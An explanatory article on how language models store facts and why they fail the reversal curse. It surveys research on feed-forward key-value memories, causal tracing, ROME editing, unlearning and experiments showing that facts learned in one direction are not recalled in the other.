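# Direction-specific and language-specific encodings of the same fact in language models

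## What does it mean for a model to store a fact more than once?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It learns many facts during training and can then answer questions about them without consulting a document, but its answers are less consistent than a database's. A model may correctly answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) but fail on "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", although the same fact answers both questions. It may also answer a question correctly in English and get it wrong in Hindi.

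Researchers call the first failure the reversal curse: a model trained on "A is B" does not produce A when asked about B. Experimenters can reproduce this with invented facts. Both gaps might arise because the weights hold a separate record of the fact for each direction and each language, or because they hold one record that the model fails to retrieve for some questions. If the records are separate, correcting or deleting the fact through the English question might leave the others unchanged. Telling the two explanations apart requires a rough picture of how a model stores a fact.

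### Tokens, hidden states and fact triples

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights (the model's numerical parameters, often billions of them) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them by hand. If "The Space Needle is located in the city of" is usually followed by "Seattle" in the training text, the model comes to give "Seattle" a high probability there.

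A language model processes its input through a series of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in much of the early work, has 48. At every token position the model keeps a vector, called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it in two steps. Attention first adds information from other positions, which in next-word models can only be earlier ones. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, then processes each position separately and adds the result. The model computes its prediction from the final hidden state at the last position.

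*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Every relation r has an inverse r⁻¹. The inverse of "capital of" is "has as its capital", and (France, has as its capital, Paris) is true exactly when the original triple is. A forward question follows the order in which the fact appeared in training or in an edit, and a reverse question follows the opposite order. Some relations, such as "located in", don't make a fair test because their reverse questions have many right answers. Thousands of places are located in France, for example. A reverse question has a single right answer only if one subject has that relation to the object.

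Translating a statement of a fact changes its tokens but not the triple. The triple is therefore a notation for what is true, and the model's weights may not contain a single representation that corresponds to it.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The usual account of where models store facts starts with the feed-forward layer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the layer's two weight matrices work much like a lookup. The layer measures how strongly its input matches each row of the first matrix (a key), then adds up the rows of the second matrix (the values), weighted by the strength of each match. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 text passages that best matched each key. The students found a recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages about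 television shows. However, single keys do not hold single facts. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its values.

Work on editing uses a slightly different convention. Meng and colleagues treat the whole second matrix, W, as the memory, and take as the key k the full vector of activations that reaches it. The value is then simply

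v = Wk.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats the activations as keys. From here on, a key is the input vector that triggers a stored association, and a value is the resulting output vector.

How can one matrix hold many pairs? Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse the simplest construction. For each input x with vector e_x, and an associated output with vector u_x, add the outer product u_x e_xᵀ to the matrix:

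W = Σ u_x e_xᵀ.

Multiplying W by e_x returns u_x plus a little interference from the other pairs. Each of those pairs contributes its output vector, scaled by the overlap between its input vector and e_x. These overlaps are small if the vectors point in random directions in a high-dimensional space. Nichani and colleagues prove that a d × d matrix can store on the order of d² associations this way, up to logarithmic factors.

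This construction stores each fact in one direction. Suppose one term of the sum maps the vector for Paris to the vector for France. When W multiplies the vector for France, that term contributes almost nothing, because the two vectors barely overlap, and the little it does contribute points towards France. Recovering Paris would require multiplying by the transpose of W, which the model never does when it answers a question. In this idealised memory, the inverse fact therefore needs its own term. The vectors of a trained model are not random, so this toy case shows only why separate storage would be unsurprising.

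### How the object comes out

Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They ran the model on a prompt, ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens to make the right answer less probable, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring internal values from the clean run at chosen places. If restoring a value brings the answer back, that value must carry information the answer depends on. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring feed-forward outputs from consecutive middle layers at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention outputs at that token recovered 1.6 points.

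Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from there to the answer, in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. Their account has three stages:

1. The subject's last token gathers information about the subject. Projected onto the vocabulary, the hidden state there came to favour words that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, for close to half of its top 50 words. Switching off early feed-forward updates cut that share by about 88%, and switching off attention updates by less than 30%.
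2. The relation reaches the final token. Cutting the final position off from the relation's words lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Cutting it off from the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and the critical layers for the subject came later.
3. Attention reads the object out of the subject's hidden state. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, some attention update to the final position already had the eventual answer as its top word.

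Reading out a fact requires selection, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state before attention promoted it. Some of the factual content also sits in the attention weights. In 30.2% of these read-outs in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's own parameters linked the subject to the answer. This fits a proof by Nichani and colleagues that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either attention weights or feed-forward weights.

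The account also varies by model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. They found that early attention layers contributed more to recall than feed-forward layers did in Qwen (Alibaba's model family) and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, but their tests do not fully agree. When they corrupted the attention layer with the most concentrated effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the recovered effect fell by only 8%, against 84% for the corresponding feed-forward layer. Zeroing early attention outputs, however, hurt recall badly. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can flow around a single blocked attention layer. Early attention seems to matter in Qwen-based models in a way it mostly does not in GPT models, but whether it matters more than the feed-forward layers depends on the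 test.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) depart further from the memory picture in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and found the facts in the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before any layer runs. Each subject's embedding was roughly a sum of components, one for each relation, and the feed-forward layer only selected the component for the relation in the query. To check this, they froze the feed-forward layer, drew new random facts, and set the embeddings to encode them. The model then answered a substantial share of the new questions with no further training, which it could not have done if the feed-forward layer were a lookup table for the old facts.

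The evidence is weaker for pretrained models. In five of them, linear maps could recover a subject's attributes from its hidden state, best in the middle and later layers, but this does not prove that the models use that information. If the geometric account holds in large models, a fact about Paris would be stored in the vector for Paris, and answering the reverse question would still depend on what the vector for France contains.

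### Changing a fact: edits and unlearning

Model editing changes a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining. The method of Meng and colleagues, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), takes the equation v = Wk literally. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it picks one middle feed-forward layer and computes two vectors. The key k is the average activation at the last token of "Space Needle", taken over several short preceding texts. The new value v* comes from a search for an output vector which, put in place at that token, makes the model predict "Paris" while leaving its continuation of "Space Needle is a" about as it was. Define the change vector as the gap between the new value and the old one,

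d = v* − Wk,

and add to W the matrix

ΔW = d kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row, and C is the second-moment matrix of keys over ordinary text, the average of k kᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 token positions in Wikipedia. The denominator is a single number, and multiplying ΔW by k cancels the fraction and leaves d, so (W + ΔW)k = v* exactly. C⁻¹ weights the update towards the parts of k that are rare in ordinary text. Of all matrices that satisfy the new equation, W + ΔW changes the existing associations least, as measured by squared error. A different key receives the same vector d scaled by some fraction α, the propagation of the edit, which depends on how much the two keys overlap after C⁻¹ reweights them. MEMIT builds on this method to write many facts at once, and AlphaEdit builds on it by confining the change to directions that leave the keys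 of other facts nearly untouched.

On 7,500 deliberately false facts in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more probable than the true one in 100% of the edited prompts and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, which should not change, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. However, Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" are separate associations for ROME, and that "altering both requires two edits". The formula suggests this is because paraphrases about the Space Needle share its last token and so have nearly the same key, whereas a question about Seattle has a different key.

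Unlearning sets out to make a model lose chosen facts, and it works by further training. The developer collects a forget set D_f, of questions x with the answers y that the model should lose, and a retain set D_r of material it should keep. With ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y | x), the usual prediction error, the simplest version minimises

L = −E over D_f of ℓ(x, y) + λ · E over D_r of ℓ(x, y),

where E denotes an average and λ sets how much weight retention gets. Minimising L drives the error up on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set. Many variants replace the forget term, for example by training the model towards a refusal. The loss contains no key and no layer. Gradient descent can therefore satisfy it with any weight change that suppresses the answer, including one that leaves the association in place and blocks its path to the output.

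### What counts as a copy

People who say that a model "has one representation" of a fact may mean any of three things.

Saying that a model stores a fact once may mean that it answers both forms of the question. Researchers can test this just by asking in both directions, or both languages, and recording the answers or the probability of the right one. However, a model can pass even if it learned each form separately, since a training corpus may well contain both "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris".

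When researchers say that two forms of a fact share storage, they may mean that the forms pass through similar internal states. To test this, they compare hidden states, train a probe (a small classifier) on one form and test it on the other, or transplant a state from one run into another and see how the answer changes. Causal tracing is another such method. Similar states make shared storage more likely but don't prove it, because two similar states, used as keys, may still differ in the respects that determine which value the layer returns.

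Or they may mean that one weight change alters both forms. To test this, the experimenter edits or unlearns the fact using one form and then questions the model in the other. The test needs controls, because a change that damages the whole model will alter every answer. ROME's evaluation uses neighbouring subjects for this purpose, and unlearning experiments use a retain set.

A copy is a stored association that serves one form of a question and that a weight edit can change without changing the associations that serve other forms. The definition leaves out where the association sits in the network because location has proved a poor guide to what an edit can do. Hase and colleagues (2023, cited by Geva and colleagues) changed facts by editing weights away from the places where localisation methods had put them. The definition also doesn't give every rewording its own copy, since ROME's edits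 carried over to nearly all paraphrases.

Whether a model appears to store a fact once or twice depends on the method used to change it. If an edit changes the model's answer about Paris but not its answer about France, the two associations are separate under that edit, though a broader intervention might still change both. Conversely, a long training run that removes both answers may have suppressed two separate copies.

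## Can a model trained on a fact in one order answer the question in the other order?

In 2023 three research groups independently found that a model trained on a fact in one order usually can't answer the question in the other order. One group taught invented facts to existing models, another trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, and the third estimated which training passages most affected a large model's predictions.

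All of them used invented facts somewhere in their tests, because results with real ones are hard to interpret. A real fact may appear in both orders in the training text, which outsiders can rarely search. An invented fact appears only in sentences the experimenter wrote.

### Invented celebrities

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models, meaning they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of texts. The texts were short sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions. The researchers intended each description to fit only one person, so that the reverse question would have a single right answer.

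Berglund and colleagues divided 90 facts at random into three sets of 30. In one set the name always came before the description, and in another the description always came before the name. Facts in the remaining set appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that facts can come either way round. With 30 paraphrases for each fact in each order, this made 3,600 training sentences. The test used ten new prompts per fact, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly. These are the results for the largest GPT-3, averaged over several training runs:

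| How the training text gave the fact | Question in the trained order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% score is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description, which is harder to match exactly than a name. The test that scored 0.1% also required a description, so it is weaker evidence that the model can't answer in the other order. The 0.0% score is stronger evidence, because the model was given the description and needed only a name it had seen many times in training. Picking one of the 30 names at random would have scored about 3%.

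A model that fails to produce the correct name might still give it a higher probability than it gives wrong names. Berglund and colleagues tested this by comparing the log-probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a randomly chosen wrong name. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 runs, three at each of four model sizes. Each run had only 30 facts, so the tests could have missed a small benefit, but the correct name had a slightly lower average log-probability than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs.

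Berglund and colleagues were trying to establish a negative result, so they also looked for a training set-up in which reversal would work. They did not find one:

- The failure was the same at every size of GPT-3 they tried, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, a model family from Meta.
- Reverse accuracy stayed near zero under every combination of learning rate and batch size, 20 of them on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama.
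- Paraphrases, which had helped models generalise from stated facts in the group's earlier work, did not help here.
- Neither did the facts shown in both orders, although they made up half of all the training sentences.
- With 40,000 training sentences instead of 3,600, the smallest GPT-3 recalled names from descriptions 99.9% of the time in the trained order. It scored 0.0% on both kinds of reversal.
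- Prompt tuning, which leaves the weights alone and trains only some extra input vectors, gave the same result in Llama. A reversed prompt with the right description predicted the name no better than one with somebody else's description.

The failure of the both-order facts suggests that the models did not learn a general pattern in how people write. People vary the order in which they mention things, so a text that contains "A is B" is more likely than other texts to also contain "B is A". A good learner would therefore raise the probability of the second sentence after reading the first. Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a failure of meta-learning (learning, from many examples, how to learn from new ones). They are more careful about calling it a failure of logic, because language models learn to predict what people write, and a model might in principle have made the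 deduction without its answers showing it.

### Real parents and their children

A second experiment used real people and no fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDB and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, ten times per parent, since the parent might have other children. GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs. (The caption of one of their charts gives 28%, without explaining the difference.)

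This is the source of the Tom Cruise example, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Berglund and colleagues suppose that this text mentioned the celebrity before the parent more often than after, which would fit the reversal curse, but they could not check. The 33% may also include pairs that appeared in both orders in the training text.

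The choice of pairs also favours one direction. The list includes a pair only if GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score on the parent question within the list is 100% by construction, and the 33% should not be compared with 79%. If the experimenters had started from obscure parents and kept the pairs for which GPT-4 could name the child, the selection would have favoured the child question.

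GPT-4 may also have withheld answers it could have given, since OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals and the prompt offered "I don't know" as an acceptable answer. To rule this out, Berglund and colleagues repeated the test on Llama models that had received no training as assistants. These were also much better at naming the parent than the child. This addresses the concern about refusals, but the Llama models were tested on the same pairs, which had been chosen based on GPT-4's success.

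### Instructions in two orders

The third experiment avoids a problem with the first, in which one direction asks for a name and the other for a description. Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web", and turned them into instructions. One training set told the model to answer a given question with a given answer. The other put the answer first, telling the model to give that answer when it saw the question. The training text also included 1,000 of the pairs as plain questions followed by their answers, which showed the model how to apply the instructions. The remaining 100 pairs were used for testing.

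Both groups of models took the same test and differed only in the word order of their instructions. Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters scored above 80% when the instruction had put the question first, and below 7% when it had put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute most of the second group's correct answers to chance. Many of the answers suit more than one question, so a model can sometimes be right by repeating a related answer from training. The second group also saw 1,000 worked examples, each pairing an answer-first instruction with its question-first use, but did not extend the pattern to the other 100 instructions.

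### Facts stated in the prompt

The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a sentence in one order and asked for the fact in the other. Every model size scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, with 350 million parameters, which scored 96.67% in one. But even the model with 175 billion parameters cannot reverse a sentence that it learned in training.

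This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models don't understand that "is the director of" and "was directed by" describe the same fact. Experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) support this conclusion. They separated word order from the meaning of the inverse relation and traced the failure to word order.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the comparison on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. With the entire training set in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect on the reverse questions. After fine-tuning on the same text, it was almost never right, even though it only had to choose the correct name from four. A model with no fine-tuning did about as well as guessing. The fine-tuned model did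 worse than guessing because it always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. The same bias may explain why the correct name was slightly less probable than a random one in most of the GPT-3 runs.

Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Fine-tuning on articles about this hierarchy produced more correct reversals than guessing would. They suggest that other sentences in the articles supported the reverse answer. For example, with real words, a model trained on "birds include eagles" might reach "eagles are a type of bird" with the help of "eagles have wings", using the association with wings rather than reversing the original sentence. Facts about an invented film director lack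 such supporting sentences.

### Models trained from scratch

The reversal curse might have been a side effect of fine-tuning alone, which uses far less text than the original training, or pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested models they had trained from scratch, so they controlled all of the training text.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name and then, in six sentences, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city. They call the reverse task, naming the person from these attributes, "inverse search". They trained the models on inverse questions and answers for half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose biographies the models had also read.

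Accuracy on inverse search was close to zero, even in the easiest version, which supplied all six attributes and asked only for the first name. The first names came from a list of 400, so guessing would have been right about once in 400 tries. Inverse search still failed when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote each biography five times, shuffled its sentences and put the full name in every sentence. It also failed when they trained on the biographies and questions together, in case the usual order, biographies first and questions later, was the cause. It failed again with larger models of three designs and with data on up to 5 million people.

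Two checks show that the models did poorly on inverse questions despite having learned the facts. Models that had read five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person answered forward questions, such as where a person was born, with a mean accuracy above 96.6%. When Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the person's name, accuracy on the inverse questions rose, so the models could evidently answer such questions when their training text had put the words in that order.

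Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that generative language models cannot do inverse search at all unless the data state the fact in reverse. That is a strong conclusion to draw from experiments on one kind of synthetic text. The people described in that text have randomly drawn attributes, so nothing else in the data could support the reverse answer in the way Lampinen and colleagues describe.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. As with the celebrity parents, nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and they offer the numbers only as an illustration. With the Bible, however, GPT-4 could often find the preceding verse. It wrote down the number of the verse it was given, subtracted one, and recited the verse with the new number.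 Bible texts print verse numbers both before and after the verses, so every step followed an order that GPT-4 had seen in training. A correct answer to a backward question therefore doesn't show that the model recalled anything in reverse order.

### Word order and the influence of a training passage

Neither set of experiments shows what happens when a large model is pretrained on ordinary text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, investigated this by estimating how training passages affect the predictions of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much a model's prediction would change if the training set contained one more copy of a given passage. To avoid retraining, it uses the gradient and curvature of the training loss to approximate how the extra copy would change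 the weights, then computes the effect of that change on the prediction.

Grosse and colleagues looked for the passages that most increased a model's probability of completing "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". The top passages contained both the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States", with the phrase consistently before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote passages about Zorald Pfaff, the fictional first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured each passage's influence on the matching prediction. Reworded passages kept a high influence as long as the name came after the rest, but their influence fell sharply when the name came first.

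Some influence remained even then, but it had little to do with the fact. Deleting the mention of the presidency from a passage that began with the name did not change the passage's influence. The passage made the words "Zorald Pfaff" more probable in general, without connecting them to Astrobia. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, showed the same pattern.

Order also mattered in translation. When a model translated an English paragraph into Mandarin, the 100 passages that most influenced the prediction were mostly English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order of the languages in these passages cut their influence to a tenth or less. In the one example they print in full, influence fell by a factor of only about four, from 0.116 to 0.030. However, the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so little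 of the remaining 0.030 can come from the pairing of the two languages.

These estimates describe small changes around the weights of a finished model, and Grosse and colleagues warn that training might teach a model to generalise across word orders through larger rearrangements that the method cannot detect. They also computed influence only through the feed-forward layers, so they would miss any association the model holds in its attention weights or embeddings. The first concern is reduced because Berglund and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li found the same asymmetry by training their models in full and then testing them directly.

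### From generalisation to storage

Experiments indicate that when a model that predicts the next word has seen a fact in only one order, and nothing else in its training supports the reverse answer, training on that order does not make the reverse answer more probable. The evidence covers fine-tuning and pretraining, and models from a few hundred million to 175 billion parameters. It tells us much less about facts that people often write about, because the training text probably contains them in both orders. The gap between forward and reverse questions has narrowed but not closed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that frontier models are still weaker on reverse questions, and argue that this is because the models fail to recall facts they have stored.

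Their argument is possible because the 2023 experiments did not settle what the weights contain. Berglund and colleagues measured the probability of a name after particular prompts. Chance-level results mean that none of those prompts leads to the name, but they don't show whether training stored a one-way association from name to description or a looser link between the two that the prompts fail to reach. Berglund and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A without a matching change to B, and they cite the one-way edits of ROME as circumstantial support. They add that this doesn't rule out a model that has learned to store such pairs symmetrically and so escapes the curse.

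The influence estimates come closest to evidence about storage. If a passage in one order has almost no influence on an answer in the other, the change it would make to the feed-forward weights barely changes that answer, so in that respect the two orders behave like separate copies. But Grosse and colleagues estimated the effect of adding a passage about an invented fact, which the model did not yet hold in either direction. If a model has learned an invented fact in only one order, there is only one association to find.

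The harder case is a fact that the model can answer in both directions because it was trained on both. Berglund and colleagues included 30 such facts in their training data, but only to help with the other facts, and never tested them. Allen-Zhu and Li got inverse search to work by rewriting the biographies, but did not examine whether the forward and inverse answers then depended on the same weights. Testing this would require changing the answer in one direction and checking whether the answer in the other direction also changed.

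## Why does next-word training favour the order in which a fact was read?

For a sentence with tokens x₁, x₂, …, next-word training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

Suppose that A, "is" and B are one token each. The sentence "A is B" then adds three predictions to the loss: p(A), p(is | A) and p(B | A is). A reverse question depends on p(A | B r⁻¹), the probability that A follows B and the inverse relation r⁻¹, which is not in the loss. Training on the sentence does make A slightly more probable as an opening word, whatever the topic, which matches what Grosse and colleagues saw when the name came first in their passages about Zorald Pfaff.

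In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the loss matters by fine-tuning the same GLM models with either next-word prediction or blank filling, in which the model restores a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides. On Berglund and colleagues' invented people, the models with 2 and 10 billion parameters answered none of the reverse questions after next-word training, but 88% and 74% of them, respectively, after blank filling.

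In probability theory the two directions are tied together. Since p(A) p(B | A) = p(B) p(A | B), someone who knew p(A) and p(B | A) for every candidate A could work out the reverse by Bayes' rule:

p(A | B) = p(A) p(B | A) / Σ p(A′) p(B | A′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates A′. Nothing in next-word training makes a model carry out this calculation. It would have to test every name it has learned against the description, whereas it computes p(A | B) by processing one prompt that starts with B. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, define the problem in these terms. A model can fit a sentence almost perfectly when it predicts the tokens from left to right, and badly when it predicts the same tokens in another order.

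Bayes' rule would not be enough in any case, because it links A and B within one sentence, where A comes first, and the reverse question puts A after B in a different sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that learn by filling in hidden words. Learning to restore A at the start of "A is B" does not explain why a model would also produce A at the end of "B is A". A consistent probability distribution can make one sentence common and the other very rare. To connect them, the model must have learned that they state the same fact.

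Training on "A is B" does not directly train the model to give the reverse answer. It could still affect that answer indirectly, because the same weights compute every prediction, so a training step that raises p(B | A is) also changes many other outputs. Whether it changes p(A | B r⁻¹), the probability of A given B and the inverse relation, depends on how the weights store the fact.

### A memory with two facts

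Nichani and colleagues analyse an associative memory M = Σ b aᵀ, where a is an input vector and b is the output stored for it. Such a memory could store the facts that Paris is the capital of France and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. If Paris, Tokyo, France and Japan each have a vector with a single 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, the columns of M correspond to inputs and the rows to outputs.

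| Output | Input: Paris | Input: Tokyo | Input: France | Input: Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The column for Paris returns France, but the column for France is empty, because only the transpose Mᵀ would map France back to Paris. To answer the reverse questions, the memory needs two more 1s, in the upper right of the table. These are separate weights from the two in the lower left, so editing one pair doesn't change the other. The memory would then hold two copies of each fact, by the definition of a copy used here.

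Gradient descent produces this pattern without anyone designing it. Let the memory's outputs serve as scores for the possible answers, and let p be the vector of probabilities that those scores imply. One training step of size η on the pair (a, b) changes the matrix by

ΔM = η (b − p) aᵀ.

When the input is now b, the output changes by η (b − p)(aᵀb). This is zero if a and b are orthogonal. If aᵀb is small and positive, the step raises the score of b and slightly lowers the score of a, whereas answering the reverse question requires raising the score of a.

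For any weight matrix inside a larger network, the update at each token position has the same form, an error signal multiplied by the transpose of the vector that entered the matrix there. Reading "A is B" therefore strengthens the answer B for keys like those the model forms while reading "A is". The reverse question produces keys from B and r⁻¹. The model also forms a key for B while reading the original sentence, but at that point it learns to predict the token after B, often a full stop. *DiffER* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to this property of feed-forward layers, in which "value access does not trigger keys". This explanation depends on interpreting these layers as memories, which is better supported for some models than for others.

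A model that stored every association in both directions would make errors as a result. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of "John is tall", from which a symmetric loss might teach a model to write "tall is John". Reversal is therefore useful only if it depends on the relation between the terms.

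### What forward-only training leaves in the weights

Zhu and colleagues proved results for two simplified models. The first is a single matrix that scores each possible next token given one input token. Its training data contain many pairs in both orders, which could in principle show that the orders are equivalent, and one pair in a single order. If the token vectors are random and have enough dimensions, the reverse loss on that last pair obeys

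L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where t is training time and ε can be as small as one likes, given enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the training loss could fall to a millionth of its starting value while the reverse loss stayed above 87% of its own.

The second model is a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences: an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained order but never exceeds 1/M in the reverse order, where M is the vocabulary size. The scores depend only on the first token's row of weights, and the row for the second entity, B, stays at zero because no training sentence about this fact starts with B. However, the relation token has no influence on the prediction, so the model could not express the rule that one relation is the inverse of another. Its failure to apply that rule is therefore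 weak evidence about models that could express it.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), analyses a one-layer model that adds a contribution from the subject to one from the relation. Both are computed with the same matrix W, which is the product of two trained matrices. The model can answer all the training questions correctly with many settings of W. Under the paper's assumptions, gradient descent tends towards the setting with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of singular values) among those that give the correct answer a higher score than every wrong one, by a fixed margin.

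Their matrix has the same layout as the table above, with forward facts in the lower-left block and reverse facts in the upper-right block. Ma and colleagues prove that after training on N forward facts alone, a reverse question gives all N candidates exactly the same score. The reverse block of the favoured solution is zero. A simplified calculation shows why. If a matrix has a forward block F and a reverse block R in opposite corners and zeros elsewhere, its nuclear norm is the nuclear norm of F plus that of R. The training questions constrain only F, so the total is smallest when R is zero.

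The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model has one layer and no feed-forward layer, and its attention always weights the subject and the relation equally.
- Each entity is a single token, whose vector never changes and overlaps with no other entity's vector.
- The vector for r⁻¹ is the exact negative of the vector for r.
- The training set contains forward facts and nothing else, and the minimisation problem has a single solution.

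A full language model meets none of these conditions. The third condition makes the failure more striking, because the experimenters gave the model the connection between the two relations. With the optimal weights in the proof, the model answers a reverse question by scoring every entity of the right type slightly above every entity of the wrong type. It therefore gets the kind of answer right but cannot choose between the candidates. In a simulation with ten facts, the trained weights matched the theory, and the correct reverse answer ranked about the same as before training.

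The fourth condition matters most. Ma and colleagues prove that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which state no reverse fact, to the training data fills in the reverse block. The forward-only theorem therefore applies to one kind of training data and does not show that next-word models cannot reverse facts.

### Two representations of one entity

Even if reading "A is B" never trains a model on "B is A", the model could learn from the many other examples in web text that "husband of" is the inverse of "wife of", and apply that rule to new couples. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) try to explain why this doesn't happen. The binding problem, a term from cognitive science, is the question of how a brain or network combines scattered pieces of information into one coherent object.

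Wang and Sun first showed that ordinary next-word transformers can learn to reverse facts when the input is simple enough. They invented six pairs of inverse relations and two separate sets of entities, representing each entity as a single symbol with its own learned vector. Training included both directions of every fact about the first set, but only one randomly chosen direction of each fact about the second. The test asked for the missing direction. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored from 0.81 to 0.975, and generally did better when the first set was larger. These are each model's best test scores from any point in training, so they somewhat overstate performance.

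In the next experiment, each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. With 50,000 entities in the first set, ordinary transformers scored 0.0% on the reverse questions, whatever their depth and whether or not they used the same vectors for reading and writing tokens.

Wang and Sun propose two causes, the first of which they call inconsistency. A model forms its representation of a subject in the lower layers, once it has read the whole name, but forms its representation of an object in the upper layers, as it prepares to write the answer. If its subject and object representations of Mary Lee Pfeiffer don't match, the model has no single representation of her to connect what it learned about her as an answer with a question that begins with her name.

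The second cause is entanglement, which means that learning about one entity disturbs another. Let a and b be the vectors that a feed-forward layer produces for two entities, and let α and β be the activations that produce them. One training step that involves both entities changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b.

The first term is the correction for a. The second is the correction for b, which affects a in proportion to the overlap between the two sets of activations. Two people with similar names have overlapping activations, so what the model learns about one of them also changes what it predicts about the other. In the small memory above, an update likewise affects other inputs in proportion to their overlap with the trained one.

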